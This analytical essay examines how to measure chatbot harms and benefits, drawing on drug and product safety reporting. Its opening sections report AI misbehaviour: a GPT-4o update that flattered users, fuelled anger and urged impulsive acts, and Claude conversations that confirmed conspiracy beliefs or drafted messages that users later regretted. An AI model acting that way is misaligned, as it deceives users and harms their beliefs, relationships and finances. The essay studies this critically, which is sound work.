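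### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to OpenAI in April 2025. In the year since launching GPT-4o, it had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The next update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

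The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, thought its behaviour felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

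OpenAI launched the new model because the numbers were favourable, despite a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. As well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

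User feedback was part of the evidence OpenAI monitored that weekend, and it counted against the model even though earlier feedback had helped get the model approved. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two sets of feedback differed. One possible reason is that users can describe a problem nobody is measuring when they write a complaint, but not when they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its testers. I would give this one success by the testers less weight than it seems to deserve, because outsiders heard about their doubts only after the launch went wrong.

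OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they had doubts about nearly every update, their doubts about this one were weak evidence of a problem.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an early trial phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. Volunteers may well describe problems in more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating allows, but they are another self-selected group. OpenAI also admitted that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery probably matters more in those conversations than in requests for code.

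### Approval from users with false beliefs

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured how users rate conversations that may be bad for them. They call people *disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows all this, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation disempowers the user. In one pattern, Claude told users that ordinary events confirmed a conspiracy against them. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

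To find out how common this is, the researchers took 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not anyone had rated them. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the potential for harm in the rest from none to severe. Severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1% on software development, which made up roughly 40% of use.

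Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that went against their values. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably lower bounds, because many users who regret following Claude's advice never return to say so.

To measure approval, the researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation. This pattern held for all three kinds of potential and was consistent across subjects, so it isn't merely a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

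Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Some users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But ratings stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs. One group of these users thanked Claude for "saving the day" or told it that it had opened their eyes. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, with consequences that included lost money and legal trouble. Most still believed what Claude had told them.

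These grateful users are the hardest problem for anyone who relies on testimonials because, like some of the people who emailed Altman about cosmic secrets, they may be worse off even though the company counts them as helped. If an update leads 100 more people to send messages they regret and press thumbs-down, and 100 more to adopt false beliefs and press thumbs-up, the ratings cancel out. The company sees no change, although 200 more people have been harmed. Surveying the second group would not reveal the harm, so someone has to check the belief itself, or what happened to the person's money, health and relationships.

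These results call for caution because users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a franker response at the same point. The researchers saw one conversation at a time, and only with Claude. An AI model also classified which beliefs were distorted, and it could have mislabeled true ones, since some people who say they are being followed are right. In validation, the model's grade fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that marked everything "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases.

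Disempowerment potential also became more common among rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This may reflect a change in the model, in its users, or in which users choose to rate conversations. Sharma and colleagues point out that as models improve, fewer people have ordinary failures to complain about. If 20 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 300 complaints about simple mistakes then disappear, the share rises from 2% to 2.9% even though the number of such conversations is still 20.

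Users' approval may affect a model only indirectly, because developers often train a *preference model* to predict which responses people would choose and then use its scores as a reward. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They invented 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering responses, had Claude write 32 responses to each, and looked at which ones the preference model ranked highest. Selecting more strictly for high scores didn't change the share of disempowering responses much. The preference model was therefore less biased towards such responses than the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

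Anthropic also uses ratings to find difficult test cases. It searched conversations that users had shared through the thumbs buttons for ones in which older models had been sycophantic, gave new models the first part of each, and graded how they continued. On relationship advice, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This use doesn't require the raters to be typical or even right about whether Claude helped them. But it biases the comparison somewhat, because the test includes only conversations in which an older model failed, so a new model with different weaknesses would look better than it is.

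### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed about AI by Claude. It published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The 80,508 participants came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. Claude asked them what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and then whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision. Claude also sorted the answers, and 81% of participants said yes. The largest group, 32%, described getting work done faster. Another 17% had used AI as a thinking partner, and 6% had received emotional support.

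The 81% is the share of participants who reported at least one good experience with AI. Someone whom AI had helped once and misled twenty times could truthfully answer yes. Participants were also talking about AI in general, so the figure doesn't measure what Claude had done.

Anthropic itself cautions that the people interviewed were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. Kirchner, in *AI Use*, written for the German technology site heise, makes the same objection but adds that such people at least know what they are talking about. Their experience is useful for learning how AI helps, but not for estimating how often it does.

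A large sample can't correct for the people missing from it. In a random sample of 80,508 people, chance alone would move the 81% by about 0.3 percentage points either way. If there were one person who had given up on AI for every two active users, and only 40% of those who gave up would say yes, the figure for everyone who had tried AI would be 67%. Leaving out the people who gave up would then cause an error about fifty times as large as the sampling error.

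Anthropic also warns that the interviewer asked for positive visions before concerns, which may have led people to dwell on the positive. In addition, the question about benefits was about the past (whether AI had *ever* helped), while the question about concerns was about the future (whether AI *could be developed* in ways contrary to participants' vision or values). This difference probably contributes to Anthropic's finding that people mostly spoke of benefits from experience and of harms as something they expected.

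It can't be the whole explanation, because some harms came up from experience very often. Anthropic paired five benefits with five opposing harms and counted how many participants had encountered each at first hand:

| Benefit | Have seen it | Opposing harm | Have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 30% | Weakened thinking | 8% |
| Better decisions | 19% | Unreliable answers | 29% |
| Emotional support | 13% | Emotional dependence | 5% |
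| Time saved | 37% | Time lost, or busier work | 17% |
| Economic gains | 19% | Economic displacement | 4% |

The two harms people had seen most often are easy to notice. A lawyer who finds a fake citation knows that the answer was wrong. Weakened thinking and emotional dependence develop slowly, and the person affected may be the last to notice. One South Korean participant talked to Claude instead of to a friend during a difficult time in their friendship, and called this a stupid choice only after losing the friend. Among teachers, 24% had seen thinking weaken, compared with 16% of students. Teachers may notice what students miss in themselves, but each teacher also observes many students and needs to have seen only one case to be counted.

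Anthropic's team most often described reading the interviews as "viscerally moving", and said that hearing people's concerns was equally motivating. A Ukrainian who cannot speak built a text-to-speech program with Claude and can now talk with friends almost in real time. A soldier credited AI friends with pulling him back to life when death was close. The team found the stories of emotional support among the most affecting, though only 6% of participants told one. A reader who judged how common each benefit was by how strongly the stories affected them would greatly overestimate emotional support.

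### Following users for six months

Anthropic said in March that it would next study whether Claude makes people's lives better over time. It published the results on December 2, 2026, in *Wellbeing and AI use*. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, the company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers with usage data. Just under 70% said in March that their lives were going well or very well, close to the figure for the general public.

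Life satisfaction, self-knowledge and relationships barely changed over the six months. Participants' sense of their own capability fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). The biggest fall was on a question about building new skills and knowledge. Scores on that question dropped by 0.27 points among participants aged 18 to 24, three times the average, but rose a little among those over 55. In interviews, 25% of the youngest group said that AI had eroded one of their skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over.

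Yet 80% of those interviewed about skills said they had improved a skill or learned a new one, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026). Both findings can be true, since people may gain particular skills while feeling less capable overall, and the two figures come from somewhat different groups of participants. But a company that had only asked users whether they had gained skills could have reported an excellent result without learning of the decline.

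The decline was unrelated to how much people used Claude, and those whose use increased felt slightly more capable. 凤凰网 concludes that AI is not to blame. The evidence does count against the simple theory that using Claude more makes people less able, but AI could still have contributed. Young people might feel less capable because of how they use it, or because they see it doing work they had hoped to be paid for. The study can't establish that AI caused the decline either, because it had no comparison group of people who don't use AI, and their confidence might have fallen just as much.

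Anthropic did find that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it. People who used it deliberately and felt in control of their use reported better wellbeing. Here too, causation could run in either direction, since someone whose life is going well may find it easier to use any technology deliberately.

The study followed people over time, which a single interview can't do, but 72% of the original participants were missing from the second survey. Capability fell by 0.09 points among those who remained. If it rose by 0.04 among the missing participants, the original group would have had no overall decline. If it fell by 0.2 among them, the overall decline would have been about 0.17, nearly twice what Anthropic measured.

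### Asking people who don't use AI

At about the same time as the 81,000 interviews, Anthropic commissioned a survey that didn't require respondents to have a Claude account. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the population. The results, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, were less positive than those of the interviews. In the survey, 64% of Americans were worried about job losses, 56% were concerned that people would become unable to think for themselves, and only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

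In the interviews, only 22% raised jobs and the economy as a concern. YouGov's figure was higher, but most of the gap may come from the questions. YouGov showed people a list of 20 possible harms and asked about each, whereas the interviewer let interviewees bring up their own. Comparing groups within the YouGov survey is fairer. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. A survey of daily users would have understated the concern of non-users by 16 percentage points.

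Anthropic suggests that experience with AI may make people better at working alongside it, or show them its limits. Survivorship offers another explanation. Someone who has lost a job to AI can't be using AI at that job every day, so daily users exclude some of the people with most cause to worry. People who dislike AI may also avoid it. Experience with AI doesn't always reassure people, either. In *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a further analysis of the interviews, Anthropic found that the people whose work AI had sped up most were more worried about losing jobs to it.

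Including non-users makes this a better guide to public opinion, but the published results cover hopes, fears and preferences, not whether AI has left each person better or worse off. They also treat all non-users as one group, although someone who never tried a chatbot and someone who quit after a bad experience have very different things to report. A future round could separate them by asking non-users whether they had used AI before, why they stopped, and how it had helped or harmed them.

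One question came close to measuring an effect. YouGov asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Roughly a fifth of the 56% who worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of the 44% who didn't worry. Anthropic infers that people so far mostly fear dependence rather than experience it. But by the same figures, about 26% of Americans expect significant disruption, and more than half of them are not worried about dependence. Many may be right not to worry, as people also rely on electricity without harm. Others may be dependent without having noticed, and asking about their worries would not reveal it.

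## What drug and product safety learned from voluntary reports

People who become dependent on a chatbot without noticing will not complain about it. Drug regulators face the same problem when a patient has a heart attack and never suspects her painkiller. They have been working on it since thalidomide, a sedative that left thousands of children with malformed limbs around 1960. According to CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft report from an international council of medical organisations, the World Health Organization (WHO) responded to the disaster by starting a programme in 1968 to share reports of suspected drug reactions between countries.

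The WHO's database held about 40 million reports by the end of 2024. The FDA used to process about six million reports a year, on products from vaccines to pet food, in seven separate databases. It began merging the databases in March 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA consolidates adverse events reporting systems*.

### From a report to a decision

Voluntary reporting starts when a patient, relative, doctor or lawyer tells a manufacturer or regulator about a suspected reaction to a drug. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) explain in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* that someone must first recognise the event, remember the drug, suspect a link and decide to report it. Patients who took the drug and felt fine almost never appear in the database of reports.

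Staff then code the report by translating the story into terms from a standard medical dictionary. This makes counting possible, but the count depends on the choice of term. For example, the dictionary has separate entries for "panic attack" and "panic reaction", and a researcher who searches for one will miss reports coded as the other. Staff or software also look for duplicates, since a patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may all report the same event.

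Next, an assessor may judge how likely it is that the drug caused the event. A common tool is the Naranjo scale, which consists of ten questions:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do earlier conclusive reports describe this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did the patient improve after stopping the drug or taking an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
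| Did the reaction return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused the reaction? | −1 | +2 |
| Did the reaction return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Was the reaction worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
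| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

An unknown answer scores 0. The drug counts as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, a probable cause at 5 to 8, a possible cause at 1 to 4, and a doubtful cause below that.

Most reports can't answer most of the questions. Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, had three pharmacy students and a drug company's doctor score 723 reports from the FDA's public files. In 99% of them, the assessors gave 0 for timing because the dates of treatment were missing. They also gave every report 0 for toxic levels, changes of dose and earlier reactions. A report with zeros on those four questions can reach 8 at most, so it can never show a definite cause. The average score was 2.5. (The public files leave out the written narratives, which the FDA's own reviewers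 can read, so the reviewers may do better.)

Even doctors treating the patient can get the cause of a harm wrong. Ueda (2026), in *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, cites a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators who didn't know which patients were taking the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment. Three of the five patients were on placebo.

Analysts therefore treat a pattern across many reports as a signal to investigate. In July 2023, the European Medicines Agency began a review after about 150 reports of suicidal thoughts or self-harm among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which include semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy). It was plausible that the drugs were the cause, because they can reach the brain and some earlier weight-loss treatments had raised the risk of self-harm.

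Follow-up studies did not confirm that the drugs raise the risk of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ueda reports only 33 suicides, suicide attempts and cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm among 32,354 trial participants who took the drugs, and says that trials have not shown a higher risk. Large studies of health records found no increase either. Many trials excluded people at high risk of suicide, so the evidence is weaker for that group. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from the weight-loss versions.

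The same drugs do seem to cause gallbladder disease. Across 76 trials, the risk was 37% higher in people who took them than in people who took a placebo or another drug. Of the seven serious harms Ueda reviewed, this is the only one that both trials and health records consistently support.

### How many reactions go unreported

To find out what a reporting system misses, researchers closely monitor a group of patients, count their drug reactions, and check how many were reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, a range over which 100 reports would represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions.

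People report serious reactions somewhat more often than others, but not reliably. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share unreported was 85%. In five studies of general practice, the median was 80% for the more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% for the serious reactions.

The reporting rate also varies widely between places. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes away in sheets. Over six years, only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme. At a single Australian centre, staff had reported 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Applying the Canadian rate to the Australian reports would overestimate the number of cases eighteenfold.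 AI companies could make a similar error if they multiplied their complaints by a standard factor.

Making reporting easier changes who reports as well as how many people do. Reports to the European Union's database have risen, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes this mainly to consumers reporting non-serious reactions after a change in the law in 2012. Among health professionals, a 2009 review found that knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting, according to *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023), which was intended to update that review.

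### Publicity and the age of a product

Reports can also increase without any increase in harm. Up to 1998, the WHO's database contained one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999 there were 42, compared with the 0.4 that Fusaroli and colleagues calculate would be expected. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, had claimed a link, and news coverage had spread the claim. Reports of autism after other vaccines also became disproportionately common, although none of these vaccines causes autism.

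It's less clear how often ordinary safety warnings increase reporting. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) compared the number of reports before and after FDA alerts. For 43 drugs, they also did this for a sham alert, a date five quarters before the real one when there was no alert. Reports rose by at least 50% in the half-year after seven of the real alerts for these drugs, and after seven of the sham alerts.

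I would not conclude from this that alerts have no effect. The sham dates came earlier in each drug's life, when its sales may have been growing faster, and growing sales also produce more reports. Hoffman and colleagues did not adjust for the number of people taking each drug. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, a company with its own platform for analysing the FDA's reports. The paper lists several earlier studies that did find a jump in reports after a warning or press coverage, mostly for a single drug or group of drugs. Most alerts probably go largely unnoticed, while a few famous ones change reporting a lot. A widely covered lawsuit over a chatbot would affect reporting as the famous alerts do.

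Another supposed pattern is the *Weber effect*, in which reports about a new drug peak at the end of its second year and then decline. J. C. P. Weber described it in 1984 using reports on seven anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain, where the authorities asked doctors to be especially watchful during a drug's first two years. He thought doctors had stopped reporting mild reactions, while reports of serious ones such as perforated ulcers stayed fairly constant.

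Later tests mostly failed to find Weber's curve. Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration*, examined 334,984 reports on 62 drugs and found that reports typically rose for about nine months and then levelled off. Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017), in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*, found five reporting patterns among 15 drugs used in cancer care, and none of the patterns matched Weber's. They could estimate reports per thousand units sold for seven of the drugs, and for most of these the rate fell in the second year, when Weber's curve should be rising. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect in one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy.

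Companies therefore have no standard curve for correcting complaint counts for a product's age. If complaints about a chatbot fall a year after launch, the chatbot may have improved, but users may also have left or stopped reporting minor problems. Sorting the complaints by severity would help distinguish these possibilities, as Weber's explanation implies.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators rarely know how many people have taken a drug, so they often compare reports with other reports. The most basic measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. Sort all the reports on two drugs by whether they mention the event of interest:

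| | Panic attack | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide | $a$ = 87 | $b$ = 33,180 | 33,267 |
| Dulaglutide | $c$ = 28 | $d$ = 54,254 | 54,282 |

These are real counts of reports to the FDA from 2018 to 2024, from Melamed, Parsi‐Zahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Semaglutide and Panic Attacks*. Dulaglutide is a similar diabetes drug, though the second row more often contains every other drug in the database. The PRR divides one share by the other:

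$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{87/33{,}267}{28/54{,}282} = \frac{0.262\%}{0.052\%} = 5.1$$

Panic attacks make up about five times as large a share of the reports on semaglutide as of those on dulaglutide. This doesn't mean the risk is five times as high, because the table doesn't show how many people took either drug. It also doesn't show how many panic attacks went unreported, so the 87 reports could represent 87 attacks or 87,000.

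The ratio can also change without any change in people's risk of panic. If another 33,267 people had reported nausea from semaglutide, the first share would halve and the PRR would fall to 2.5.

A little algebra shows what the ratio does measure. For each drug, let $p$ be the share of users who have a panic attack, $r$ the reporting rate for panic attacks, and $m$ the number of other reports per user. Since panic attacks are a tiny part of all reports, their share is roughly $pr/m$, and

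$$\text{PRR} \approx \frac{p_1}{p_2} \times \frac{r_1}{r_2} \times \frac{m_2}{m_1}$$

The number of users cancels out, so the method works without knowing how many people take the drug, but for the same reason it can't estimate incidence. If publicity doubles every kind of report on semaglutide, $r_1$ and $m_1$ both double and the ratio stays the same. But if the publicity is about psychiatric side effects, $r_1$ rises and $m_1$ hardly changes, so the PRR rises.

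This seems to have happened with semaglutide. Panic attacks rose from 6.7 per 10,000 semaglutide reports in 2018–2022 to 42 in 2023–2024, around the time of the European review. Melamed and colleagues used the reporting odds ratio, which is similar to the PRR and was also 5.1. It fell to 2.8 once they adjusted for age, sex and the reason for treatment. It fell to 1.4 when they used only reports from before July 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 2.8, which is compatible with either no effect or a doubling.

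Adjusting for the reason for treatment matters because the illness being treated can itself cause the reported harm. In the WHO's database, Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of a particular type of stroke with insulin, where 114 were expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which causes strokes. Among reports that listed diabetes, there were only 81 reports of this stroke with insulin, where 166 were expected. Comparing suicidal thoughts among users of a companion chatbot and users of a coding assistant presents the same difficulty, because lonely people choose companion chatbots.

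Many reports about one product can also hide a problem with another, an effect called *masking*. Cholesterol-lowering statins are known to cause rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) and account for 43% of all reports of it. Those reports make the condition look so common in the database that its association with the antidepressant venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010. With the statin reports removed, the association stands out from 2003. Similarly, heavy reporting of one chatbot for encouraging delusions could hide the same fault in a smaller rival.

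Disproportionality analysis can still be informative about risk. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* describes a study of 15 pairs of drugs and reactions in which higher disproportionality went with higher risk in observational studies. But the researchers had chosen pairs that regulators already considered well established, which probably made the method look more reliable than it is. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* cites a review of 100 published analyses, many of which claimed too much, either by overstating the evidence for cause or by giving clinical advice.

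### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness and insomnia. In 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he was seeing multiple severe ones in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, had independently come to suspect the drug. That November the German manufacturer withdrew it, after it had injured roughly 10,000 children.

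Many of the children injured by thalidomide had hands or feet growing almost directly from the trunk, a condition so rare that most doctors never see a case. A handful of such births in one hospital needed an explanation. Finding one still took four years, partly because nobody expected a sedative taken in early pregnancy to cause an injury discovered at birth.

Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among people old enough to have arthritis. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack while taking rofecoxib had no particular reason to suspect the drug, and a regulator with a thousand reports of such heart attacks could not have told how many would have happened without it.

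Clinical trials revealed that Merck's painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2000, the VIGOR trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients recorded heart attacks in 0.4% of those on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, and the trial could not rule this out because it had no placebo group. A second trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 people who had had bowel polyps. Those on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

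A doctor with 100 patients like those in APPROVe would have expected three events in two years instead of one or two, a difference too small for anyone to notice.

The difference between the two drugs comes down to the *background rate*, which is how often the event happens without the product. If a product multiplies the background rate by $R$, the share of cases among its users that would not have happened without it is

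$$\frac{R-1}{R}$$

McBride's figures imply that thalidomide multiplied severe abnormalities by about 13, so it caused about 92% of those he saw in exposed babies. For limb injuries alone, the share must have been close to 100%. In APPROVe, $R$ was 1.9 and the drug's share was 48%. Even a file of every heart attack among rofecoxib users would have mixed roughly equal numbers of cases the drug caused and cases it didn't, with nothing to tell them apart.

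Case reports can therefore expose a harm that is very rare without the product. If the harm is common anyway, only a comparison group can show whether the product contributes to it, however many reports arrive. Like heart attacks, most of the outcomes that people worry about with chatbots, such as suicide, depression, divorce and lost skills, are common enough to need a comparison group. A user's belief in a theory of physics that a chatbot invented for him is closer to the birth defects caused by thalidomide, because the theory can be traced to the conversation.

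### Toyota's pedals and General Motors' ignition switch

The Consumer Product Safety Commission collects reports from the public, but American law also requires companies to report. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must tell the commission within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure may take up to ten working days to investigate. It does not have to wait for proof that the product caused an injury, and reporting is not an admission that the product is defective.

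The duty matters because a company usually hears about problems first. Peloton received its first report of trouble with the back of its Tread+ treadmill in late 2018. By the time it told the Commission, it knew of more than 150 cases of people, pets or objects going under the machine, including one in which a child died. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $19 million penalty, partly for the delay.

Cars come under a different regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which also takes complaints from drivers. In August 2009 a Lexus, made by Toyota, sped out of control near San Diego and killed four people. One of them had called emergency services from the car, and television stations played the recording. Toyota then recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick.

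By mid-February 2010, complaints alleged that sudden acceleration in Toyotas had caused 34 deaths since 2000, and by late May they alleged 89. In just under three weeks before the February count, people had reported 13 deaths from crashes going back as far as 2005. A graph of complaints by the date they arrived would have shown a sudden epidemic, even though many of the crashes were spread over several years. Anyone who collects complaints about a product, whether a car or a chatbot, should record both when the incident happened and when it was reported.

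Many drivers suspected their Toyotas' electronics. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to investigate, and after a ten-month study the two agencies reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault capable of causing dangerous acceleration. NHTSA had also read the data recorders from 58 crashed Toyotas whose drivers blamed sudden acceleration. In 35 of them, the recorder showed no braking, which suggests that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Publicity had exaggerated the problem, but the floor mats and sticking pedals were real hazards, and in 2014 Toyota admitted misleading the public about them and paid $1.2 billion.

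The ignition switch in General Motors' (GM) Chevrolet Cobalt and several of its other small cars turned too easily. A knock from a knee or the weight of a heavy bunch of keys could switch off the engine, power steering and airbags. GM heard of cars stalling this way around the Cobalt's launch in 2004. Its engineers classed the problem as a matter of customer convenience, and the company advised dealers to tell customers to take heavy items off their key rings.

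In 2007, a NHTSA official proposed an investigation into airbags that failed to open in some GM cars, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from the field. A review panel decided against it because the cars did not stand out from similar models. In February 2014, GM began a recall that grew to 2.6 million cars. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The panel's comparison was sensible but limited. Airbags correctly stay shut in many crashes, so a few more failures will not stand out, just as a few more heart attacks did not. The defect was distinctive because it combined a stalled engine with a dead airbag, but complaints about stalling and airbags were in separate categories. Someone who had read the files together and asked how the switch worked might have spotted the connection after far fewer deaths. GM made that harder by fitting a better switch in later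 cars without changing the part number, so an investigator comparing old cars with new ones could not see what had changed.

An AI company could make the same mistake if one team handles complaints that a chatbot remembers too much and another handles complaints that it agrees with everything. A user might be harmed only when the chatbot does both.

### Why these systems leave benefit to trials

None of these systems invites people to report that a product helped them. For drugs, this is partly because regulators normally require trials showing that a drug works before anyone can sell it. But a trial with a few thousand patients will usually miss a harm that affects one in 50,000, so rare harm is the main thing left to discover once the drug is on sale.

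Background rates are another reason. Most patients who recover after taking a drug might have recovered without it, so a letter from one of them is much more like a report of a heart attack on rofecoxib than a report of a birth defect after thalidomide. Few benefits are as distinctive as those of a drug that reliably wakes people from an overdose within minutes.

Wrongly concluding that a drug works can also do more harm than wrongly concluding that it is dangerous. If 150 reports wrongly suggest that a drug causes suicidal thoughts, researchers spend time checking and some patients may avoid a useful treatment for a while. But people may take a drug for years instead of getting treatment that works if 150 testimonials wrongly suggest that it cures depression. Manufacturers would also have a strong incentive to collect thousands of such testimonials.

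Researchers have occasionally looked for evidence of drugs' benefits in reports of harm. *Population scale data reveals the antidepressant effects of ketamine and other therapeutics* used the FDA's database to do this, assuming that a drug which relieves depression should have fewer reports of depression than other drugs for the same condition. This is a clever way to find ideas for a trial, but it looks for a low PRR instead of a high one and so has the same weakness. A drug that attracts many reports of nausea will have a smaller share of reports about depression, even if it doesn't improve mood.

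AI companies can release a chatbot without first running trials to see whether it improves people's lives. If they copied only the drug regulators' reporting system, they would have a record of harms but no measurement of benefits to compare it with, and thank-you letters could not replace that measurement.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A tablet of rofecoxib sold in 2004 contained the same chemical as one sold in 1999, so reports from all five years concerned the same product. Chatbots change every few months, sometimes without a new name. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, far sooner than a reporting system would normally detect a pattern. If a company receives ten complaints a month about some harm and needs 50 to be confident of a signal, a model that lasts three months will be replaced after only 30. Pooling complaints across versions gives larger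 numbers but may attribute an earlier model's faults to the current one. At a minimum, each complaint needs to include the exact version and any standing instructions the company had given the model at the time.

Chatbot use has no standard dose either. Companies can count messages or hours, but an hour of debugging and an hour of discussing suicide are not equal doses. Pharmacologists usually treat a stronger effect at a higher dose as evidence that the drug caused it, and the Naranjo scale adds a point for this. With chatbots, the test can miss real harm, because one bad answer about medication could kill someone who had barely used the product. It can also wrongly implicate the chatbot, because a person already in distress may write more messages as a result.

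The hardest difference to deal with is that a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, whereas a patient's illness can affect which drug she gets but not the chemistry of the tablet. Someone who is becoming delusional will write stranger messages, and an agreeable model will write stranger replies, so the worst conversations will tend to involve the people who were already most ill. Adjusting for how ill users seem from their messages doesn't fully solve this, because earlier replies may have made those messages worse. Researchers would need to know the user's condition before the conversations began, or to test how different models respond to the same opening messages.

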